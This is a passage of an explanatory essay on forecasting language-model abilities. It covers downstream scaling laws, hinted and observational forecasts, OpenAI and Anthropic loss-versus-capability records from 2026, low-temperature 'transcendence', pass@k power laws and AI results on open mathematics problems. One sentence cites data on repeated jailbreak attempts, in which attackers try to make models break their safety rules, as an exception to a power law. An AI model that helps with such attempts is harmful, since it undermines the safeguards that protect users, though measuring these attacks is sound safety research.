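Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each test. They present this as an empirical fit and give no mechanism, but the 20-step example suggests one. When the error per step is small, −ln Q is close to 20 times that error. It is 2.11 at 90% accuracy per step, 1.03 at 95% and 0.20 at 99%. So if the error per step follows a power law, −ln Q does too, and Q follows an S-curve.

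On 12 benchmarks, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step carrying over into the second. Bhagia and colleagues had found almost the opposite: merging their two steps into one formula made four of eight forecasts worse, and the fit failed on CommonsenseQA. The two results are compatible because the merged formula had seven constants fitted to 16 models, while the direct law has two constants and was fitted to dozens of training runs. The direct law's forecasts were also easier to make, since the largest test model used only 6.7 times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit.

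Krajewski and colleagues also repeated the experiment with models trained on general web text. The law still fitted scores on eight tests well, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Extra computing power improves performance on a task only if the training text contains material relevant to it.

### How often the forecasts work

A model's average score across tasks is easier to predict than its score on a single task. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) forecast a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power needed to train it. They chose these tasks from a suite of 46 because at least one 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points on each.

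In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to extrapolate.

Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared two training datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on questions about conversations. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. One study found no trend on a yes-or-no reading test because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

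The 39% is therefore not a fixed property of tasks. It is also a strict count, because Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They counted a sudden rise as irregular even if an S-curve might describe it. Still, MMLU's predictable scaling is no guarantee that a new task will scale predictably.

The format of a question can determine whether a trend with scale appears. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of putting MMLU questions to a model. When the model answered with a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in its loss, and the best accuracy was 82%. When the model assigned a probability to the full text of each answer, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 58%. When the model saw all the options and was scored on the letter and text together, scale explained 61% and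 accuracy was 81%. With this last format, a curve predicting accuracy from loss also held for models from other developers.

The main subject of Held and colleagues is what an average hides. They trained 255 models and tracked the ratio between the errors on two kinds of text:

G = γC^Δβ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. A negative Δβ means the gap narrows as computing power C grows. In models trained on openly licensed text, loss on humanities questions started 29% higher than on science and engineering questions, and came within 5% after a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among regional varieties of English, Canadian English caught up slightly with American English, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind, even though the models improved on all of them. Varieties with more speakers online tended to improve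 faster. A forecast that is right on average can therefore be too optimistic for a less common kind of writing.

### Forecasts from other models' scores

Training a ladder is expensive, but thousands of models already exist. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. A single number, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores between models, and three numbers accounted for about 97%. Within each family, general ability rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power, but the same computing power produced different levels of ability in different families.

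Ruan and colleagues then used these few numbers in place of computing power to predict harder tasks. They chose four tasks that earlier work had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. With many more models on the chart, the apparent jumps turned into smooth S-curves. When they used weaker models to forecast the scores of stronger ones, they were typically off by 6 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 when they used computing power alone. From the results of much weaker models, the same method predicted how well GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks, in which a model has to take a series of actions. The forecasts they published in May 2024 held up well when they checked them that September on 20 newer models.

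These results are good, but the method needs the strong model's scores on ordinary benchmarks before it can predict its scores on harder ones. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, researchers still have to extrapolate its general ability from computing power, and that relation varies across model families.

Neither approach has to assume an S-curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the past scores and token-by-token losses of public models, then uses it to extrapolate the scores. The paper reports an average error of 1.99 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for S-curves.

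### When small models score near zero

Open-ended problems are harder to forecast than multiple-choice questions, because guessing earns almost nothing and small models stay at zero for longer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, with the Pythia family of models. Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and they fitted

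−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

with separate constants for each k. Forecasts from computing power became reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within about a factor of 100 of the target.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict pass@k from the probability that a model gave to the worked solutions supplied with the problems. The accuracy was similar, but the constants of this law became stable much earlier, with models trained on up to about 100,000 times less compute than the target. They found this surprising because the supplied solution is only one of many routes to a right answer. They tested just 128 problems and one family of models.

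Their fit also shows that a fitted ceiling may not hold for other models. For a single attempt, E₀ was about 2, which would cap the score at e^−2, or 14%, however much computing power went into training. The largest model in Delphi, a later family trained on different text, scores 25.9%.

Delphi is a family of models from Marin, a team that publishes its models and training methods. Will Held described it in *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit* (2026). According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's description of one of the smaller models, the team registered a forecast in advance and predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less computing power than that model took. Below about 10^21 operations, task scores stayed close to chance even while the probabilities of the right answers improved smoothly. Held therefore used Delphi to predict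 loss from computing power, but used other developers' models to predict scores from loss. This works only if models from different families with equal loss have equal ability, and Lourie and colleagues showed that they don't always.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a signal from the small models themselves. They give each model part of a worked solution. Without help, the Delphi models score near zero on GSM8K until about 10^22 operations. With a solution in which half the words are hidden, models a thousand times smaller in computing power already score above 7%. A bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model, so one S-curve can describe both. In its simplest form it is

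score = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

where H is the size of the hint and the three β's are fitted constants. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In the most accurate version, a second, stronger model that has seen the solution provides the hint by influencing the small model's choice of each token. Using Delphi models trained with up to 10^20 operations, van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the score of the 10^23-operation model to within 3 points. An S-curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The ordinary method's worst forecast, based on two small models, was nearly 100% on a mathematics competition for a model that scored 12%.

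The method is more accurate with several training runs at each level of computing power. With only one run per level, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs a verified, readable solution to every problem. Most of the evidence in this field comes from fairly easy tests, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

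### Perplexity and abilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, on their blog AI Snake Oil, that people misread scaling laws. They wrote that the laws describe only how perplexity falls, and that perplexity hardly matters to users, who care about what a model can do. They said new abilities had come with scale so far, but no regularity gave reason to expect this to continue.

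A scaling law for loss does not by itself predict task scores. Researchers have to measure how loss relates to scores on each task, and that relationship can change with the training text or the layout of the questions. But the claim that new abilities follow no regularity was too strong. As Krajewski and colleagues note, OpenAI had already forecast GPT-4's pass rate on a set of short programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, although scores on individual problems did not always improve with scale. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on tasks that others had used as standard examples of emergence, and researchers have since used hints to extend forecasts to tests that small models fail almost completely.

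Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that emergent abilities will be predictable if someone finds a measure that changes smoothly, but they say such measures are hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills. How hard they are to find is still in dispute. Researchers have found them for arithmetic, exam questions and short programs, and nearly all of these tasks have an answer key.

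### What creative tasks lack

A forecast needs a task with a consistent score and small models that can score above chance, at least with help. Short-story writing seldom meets either condition. A story has no correct version whose loss we could track, whereas worked solutions to a mathematics problem at least lead to the same number. We could measure the probability a model assigns to a prize-winning story, but a model might write an equally good story with none of the same sentences.

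The score could instead be the share of blind comparisons in which readers prefer the model's story to a professional's. A score above 50% would count as superhuman relative to those professionals. This score could keep rising past the human level, whereas one based on an answer key written by experts tends to stop there. But small models can barely keep a plot together and would lose almost every comparison, so there would be no trend to extrapolate. Giving them a hint, such as the first half of a published story, wouldn't help much because readers would partly be judging the author's half.

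Comparing models with weaker writers could produce a trend earlier, but researchers would then have to show that beating beginners predicts beating professionals. Originality adds another difficulty because it depends on what else people have read. A plot twist may impress a new reader but bore one who has seen the same model use it in fifty other stories, so the same text can receive a lower score later.

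Some creative work has a clear test. Researchers can measure whether a program runs faster than the previous best, and they can plot the speed of programs written by small models as well as large ones. A proof of an open problem is just as easy to score with a proof checker, but every model scores zero until one succeeds, and there is no worked solution from which to make hints.

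## What the loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Most published experiments on loss and ability use models far weaker than the best ones, because the leading companies kept their own loss figures secret. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic replied on 4 December with a record that starts with the first Claude, from March 2023. It appears in an article by Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The two records are the best test so far of whether loss tracks ability in the strongest models. (Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to argue that developers should agree on limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan answered that loss alone would be a poor basis for them.)

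### Loss on private code

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The company kept this code out of the training data, so the models are unlikely to have memorised it. According to Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking training runs, the team behind GPT-4.5 thought of pretraining as compression and preferred loss to task benchmarks as its main measure.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) points out that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, because Anthropic also used its own code. GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's code, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's code, which means a probability of about 76%. The two models were released a month apart and were about equally capable, so nearly all of the difference in loss must come from the code and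 how each company splits it into tokens.

Comparing even the slopes of the loss curves requires care, because if one company's code contains more predictable boilerplate, there is less loss to remove, and the same improvement in a model produces a smaller drop. It is safer to compare only the shapes of the curves, meaning when each was nearly flat and when it became steeper.

Both records plot loss against dates rather than training computation, so neither is a scaling law. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training computation on the horizontal axis. Without that information, we can't tell whether a lower loss came from a bigger training run or a better method.

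### Equal loss, unequal ability

To compare loss with ability, Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how this kind of measure works. The chance that a model with ability θ correctly answers a question of difficulty b is

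1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a sets how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Estimating all the abilities and difficulties together puts models that took different tests on the same scale. Epoch AI then set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make the numbers comparable with the ECI. The scale ranks models against each other and has no mark for human performance.

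The figures below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's charts, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each developer measured loss on its own code.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
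| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so small gaps between the companies mean little.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. The main difference is that OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. o3 scores another 6.5 points higher, with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, a larger model without that training, has the lowest loss on code of the four but the second-lowest score, 12 points below o3.

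The same figures give a rough estimate of how fast ability can grow at a fixed loss. OpenAI gained 22 ECI points in the eleven months between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, or 24 a year. Anthropic gained 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, or about 16 a year. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score from any developer has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, and by 6 a year among models without reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore matched or beat the overall trend during these periods, while the loss of their base models hardly improved. Most of OpenAI's gain came from the one-off jump to reasoning, so its rate is a poor basis for extrapolation.

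### Gains as loss fell

In 2026 both loss and ability improved a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 lower than o3's, and its index score is 27 points higher. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.042 lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and its index score is 39 points higher. Anthropic's strongest internal model, from November, has reached a loss of 0.225 and an index score of 186.3.

We can't credit all of those points to better prediction, because the companies also kept improving the later stages of training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 make a cleaner comparison, because neither is a reasoning model. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. If every further fall of 0.028 added 10 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's lower loss alone would have put it about 50 points above o3, nearly twice the actual gain.

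Anthropic's record also shows no steady relation between loss and index score. Fable 5.1 had a loss only 0.002 lower than Fable 5 but scored 4.7 points higher on the index. An internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Still, lower loss probably helps a good deal, and Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

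Particular abilities are harder to forecast. OpenAI's chart labels some of its points with achievements. From these labels, the LessWrong user gw (2026) guesses in *gw's Shortform* that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. If so, that ability appeared at a loss of about 0.76. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

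Outsiders could hardly have done so, since they had never seen the code or the earlier losses. But the remark applies beyond this chart, because nobody in 2023 could have used the methods for forecasting test scores to predict the loss at which a model would settle an open problem. The internal model that OpenAI measured in November has a loss of 0.732. If the recent trend continues, OpenAI will reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, but the curve doesn't show what a model at 0.70 will be able to do.

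### The break in OpenAI's curve

According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take six and a half years at the first rate and eleven months at the second.

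The ratio of the two slopes is 7.1, but METR's range is about 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A fit to at most 13 models, only some of them after the break, can't be much more precise.

Under the Chinchilla formula, a standard scaling law, each hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about half as many nats as the one before. If computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the loss should therefore fall by less each year. Even an equal fall each year would require faster growth in computing power or steady improvements in method, and OpenAI's loss fell faster over time.

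Branwen used a power law for the GPT-3 family in which loss is proportional to C^−0.048, where C is computing power. Under that law, OpenAI's earlier slope corresponds to computing power growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and the later slope to a factor of about 60. These estimates are crude, because the law comes from web text and has no floor, and a floor would make both numbers larger. Still, they show that ordinary hardware growth alone cannot explain the later slope.

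Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed direction when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. OpenAI's ability score kept rising at about the same pace. The clearest acceleration in ability came earlier. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived in 2024. OpenAI's ability score began rising faster then, even though its loss was nearly flat.

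### Could it be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes each loss less certain, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard file raises all the losses together. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than the losses themselves.

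A change of tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) is a harder problem. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose a model needs 900 nats to predict a file of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.900 nats per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the same file into 950 tokens, and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, its loss rises to 0.947. An uncorrected switch of this size could have hidden real progress in 2024, which would make the early slope look too shallow. Adding back 0.047 nats per token over three and a half years would cut the ratio between the slopes from 7 to about 4.5, but a switch in 2024 cannot make the loss fall faster in 2026.

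Kaplan lists other ways the loss can change without much effect on the finished model. A developer might change how the learning rate decreases at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or use test data formatted differently from the training text. Raschka suggests that some gains in pretraining may come from working out how much code to include. A model trained on more code would probably do better on a codebase, whether or not it improved at anything else.

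Anthropic's record makes it unlikely that the faster fall in loss is purely an artefact, because two companies with different code and tokenizers would have had to make similar errors in the same year. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between April 2026 and the internal model of November. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had never flattened as much.

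### Delayed scale-up, better methods and AI help

gw's explanation for the break is a backlog. In gw's view, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the obstacles gone, the company could apply all of that research and also use computing power that it had not been able to put into pretraining. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which leaves enough time for a large training run of three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis and objects that METR left it out.

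The timing and the very slow rate before the break both fit a backlog well. This explanation can be tested, because the slope should become shallower again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The internal model's loss of 0.732 gives no sign of that yet, but it is a single point from the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Better methods must account for much of Anthropic's progress. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. That threshold is about 170 times the computation used to train Chinchilla. Kaplan adds that methods have improved so quickly that the size of a training run is now a much worse guide to ability than loss is. A developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. According to Kaplan, computing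 power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Magic, a smaller company, is an independent example. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about one fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of roughly half a million dollars. With ten times more computation, Magic's model predicted text better than every publicly available base model. If one team can match a strong competitor with a fiftieth of the computation, loss can drop suddenly without a sudden increase in hardware, and a scaling law fitted to last year's models will overestimate the loss of this year's.

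AI systems may be helping researchers find these methods. In *Updates from METR report*, a response to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, Davidson (2026) concludes that extra research labour from AI has already made progress about twice as fast, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not cancelled the gain. Davidson also thinks that part of the recent speed-up happened because progress was easier to make, and gives reinforcement learning as the example.

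In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the user nostalgebraist gives a reason to doubt how much AI labour contributed. The slope of OpenAI's ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. The slope of Anthropic's trend doubled in late 2025. Because the two changes look so similar, nostalgebraist suggests that both may have been caused by large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted a year later.

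That is a good explanation for Anthropic's scores, but not for its loss, which the company measures on base models before reinforcement learning. Something else must have made the loss fall faster in 2026. There is fairly strong evidence for delayed scale-ups and better methods. Both could have happened without AI help, though AI help could have sped them up. The loss curves alone don't show whether an idea came from a person or a model.

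### Loss and output tokens

None of these explanations accounts for the steadiness of the capability indices. On 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published a hypothesis about it in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, they think models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working on a problem. A model that uses these tokens more effectively can score higher even if its base model predicts no better. The ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect progress in both prediction and token use, and the balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time.

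On this account, OpenAI's scores rose in 2024 and 2025 mostly because its models learned to make better use of long reasoning. In 2026, improvements in the quality of each token contributed more. The index could keep climbing at a constant rate if the first source slowed as the second sped up. That would be something of a coincidence, and nobody has yet shown that it happened.

But two other findings fit the hypothesis. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without any written reasoning as their loss falls. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Progress on it did not accelerate when reasoning models arrived, perhaps because extra effort helps less under those limits. Epoch AI instead suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement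 learning at this kind of task. Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. A direct test would limit every model to the same small number of output tokens and check whether its scores then follow its loss.

The records also cover a narrow range of work. Both companies measured loss on code. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check, and writing fiction is one of those tasks. Neither company has published a loss curve for novels or an index of the quality of its models' stories.

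## How a model trained on human work can surpass it

People often argue that a language model cannot do better than its sources, because pretraining rewards it only for matching them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a version of this for an idealised model. Suppose several chess players each supply an equal share of the moves in every position, and a model learns to predict those moves perfectly. The probability it gives each move is then the average of the players' probabilities of making that move. The model's moves are therefore, on average, as good as those of a randomly chosen player, so it cannot outperform the best player.

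The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to have made the move, whatever the position. On the web, the likely author depends on the topic. Astronomers write much of the text about quasars and botanists much of the text about mosses, so a model that only copied both would know more than either. The proof also assumes that the model chooses moves exactly according to its probabilities, but a user can change how it chooses with one setting.

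### Averaging out mistakes

The setting is called the temperature. At temperature T, the program running the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the model almost always picks its most probable option.

Suppose 100 weak players face a position with one good move. Forty of them find it, and the other 60 split evenly among six different blunders. A model trained on their games plays the good move 40% of the time at temperature 1, 73% of the time at temperature 0.5, and almost always near temperature zero, where it picks the players' most common move. This works only because the players make different mistakes. If 45 of them had made the same blunder, the model would almost always make that blunder near temperature zero.

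Zhang and colleagues tested this on games from the website Lichess. They trained small models, with 50 million parameters, on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models saw each game only as a string of moves, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, well above anyone they had learned from but slightly below the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, which was rated 1552.

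Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. Stronger players may share gaps in understanding, which a vote can't correct. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset did vary less than those in the other two. But three models are not much evidence, and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique.

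Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. For example, mathematicians who have all failed to prove a theorem will not produce a proof by voting.

### Combining what different people know

Sampling at low temperature can also combine the knowledge of people with different strengths. In a simple example, ten specialists answer questions from all ten of their fields, and each question has 20 possible answers. Each specialist is always right in their own field and guesses at random elsewhere, and so gets 14.5% of the questions right. On any one question, the specialist in that field gives the right answer and the other nine scatter their guesses, so the right answer gets 14.5% of the probability and each wrong answer gets 4.5%. A model trained on the answers of all ten and run near temperature zero would get every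 question right. One informed person in ten is enough, as long as the others don't share a misconception.

Research often requires combining two specialisms in the same argument. Suppose a proof needs two techniques, each known to one mathematician in a thousand, and that knowing one makes a person no more likely to know the other. Among 100,000 mathematicians, 100 know each technique, but the expected number who know both is 0.1. Quite possibly, then, no mathematician is in a position to find the proof, even though both techniques are already known. A model that has learned both would be in a position to find it.

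The mathematician Roman Sauer described a similar case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a kind of curved space) with an object from ergodic theory, a field that studies long-run average behaviour. In October 2026, the trick appeared in an OpenAI model's solutions to two open problems that Sauer considered as far apart as problems can be.

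A model that knows all the techniques still has to find the right ones for a given problem. With 10,000 techniques, it has about 50 million possible pairs, and nearly all of them are useless for that problem. The model has to try some, and having a way to check whether a pair worked helps a great deal.

### Many attempts at the same problem

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

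pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and a thousand make it almost certain. At p = 0.01%, a thousand attempts give less than a 10% chance.

For a single problem, then, the failure rate falls exponentially. Across a whole set of problems it usually falls much more slowly, following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is roughly C × p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is

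(C/b) × k^−b

so the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b. With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve it. For comparison, going from 10 attempts to 100 on a single problem with p = 10% cuts the failure rate from 35% to 0.003%. The easy problems disappear quickly, and what is left is a tail of very hard ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against up to 10,000 attempts per problem by the Pythia models on 128 competition mathematics problems. Each problem's failure rate fell exponentially, while the average across problems followed a power law. They also found an exception that supports the explanation, in data on attempts to get models to break their safety rules. One small model, Llama 3 8B, had no prompts on which attackers kept failing, so the overall failure rate fell faster than any power law.

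This is also a scaling law, with the number of attempts in place of parameters or training data. We can predict the exponent by estimating the distribution of p from a modest number of attempts, which takes 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the curve directly. But this method cannot distinguish a problem with p = 10^−9 from one the model will never solve, which is the distinction we most want to make for a famous open problem.

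### Picking the best attempt

A high pass@k is useful only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right. A proof checker can do that for mathematics. When quality is a matter of degree, a person or another model has to pick the best of n attempts, and the gain depends on how well they choose.

If the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 100 drafts is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge's scores have a correlation of r with true quality, the draft with the highest score is on average r times as far above the mean, because the rest of its high score comes from the judge's error.

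| Drafts | Gain with a perfect judge | Gain with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 |

The gains are in standard deviations. Choosing from 100 drafts with the weaker judge gives about the same gain as choosing from six with a perfect judge. Matching the perfect judge's gain from 100 drafts would take the weaker judge about two million. Improving the judge usually helps much more than writing more drafts.

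Selection can take a model past people whose average work is better than its own. If the model's average draft is one standard deviation worse than a professional's average, the best of 100 is 1.5 better with a perfect judge and 0.25 better with the weaker one. (The professional could also write 100 drafts, but at far greater cost.)

All of this depends on the drafts being different from each other. A low temperature helps by removing random errors, but it also makes the drafts more alike, and at zero all 100 would be identical. Averaging and selection therefore conflict, and the best temperature depends on how good the judge is. The bell curve is also too optimistic at the extremes, where a high score may mean only that a draft benefits from a weakness in the judge. Developers can also train the model on the attempts that pass, so that later attempts start from a higher level.

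### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, programs such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof with near-perfect reliability. Open problems also allow a demanding comparison with people, because a model that solves one has done better on it than every mathematician who had tried.

Open problems were solved much more slowly before the recent models. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from open to solved in the 20 months to August 2025, though for some, people had only rediscovered an old solution. In 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems. It used tokens worth about $2,000 in total, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

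On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through in *On mass-produced math*. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three results within days and repaired 14. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computation, and almost all came from one agent working from one prompt, according to OpenAI's statement in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

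OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made substantial progress on roughly 9% and fully solved about 6%. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between about $1,000 and $11,000 with failures included. That is still cheap, and the selection here is among many problems instead of many attempts at one problem. A mathematician who spends years on each open problem cannot try 4,000 and publish the 6% they solve.

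One paper in the collection concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, whereas people had only been able to rule out zeros in a region whose width shrinks towards nothing. The 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, which sounds like combining scattered knowledge, but it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers such as primes. Leech and colleagues say that OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this result, so it presumably cost far more than the others in the collection. Another paper settles whether an algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. People had been stuck because they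 couldn't find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model found a proof that doesn't need one.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Because a person and models did this together, it is weaker evidence about what models can do alone.

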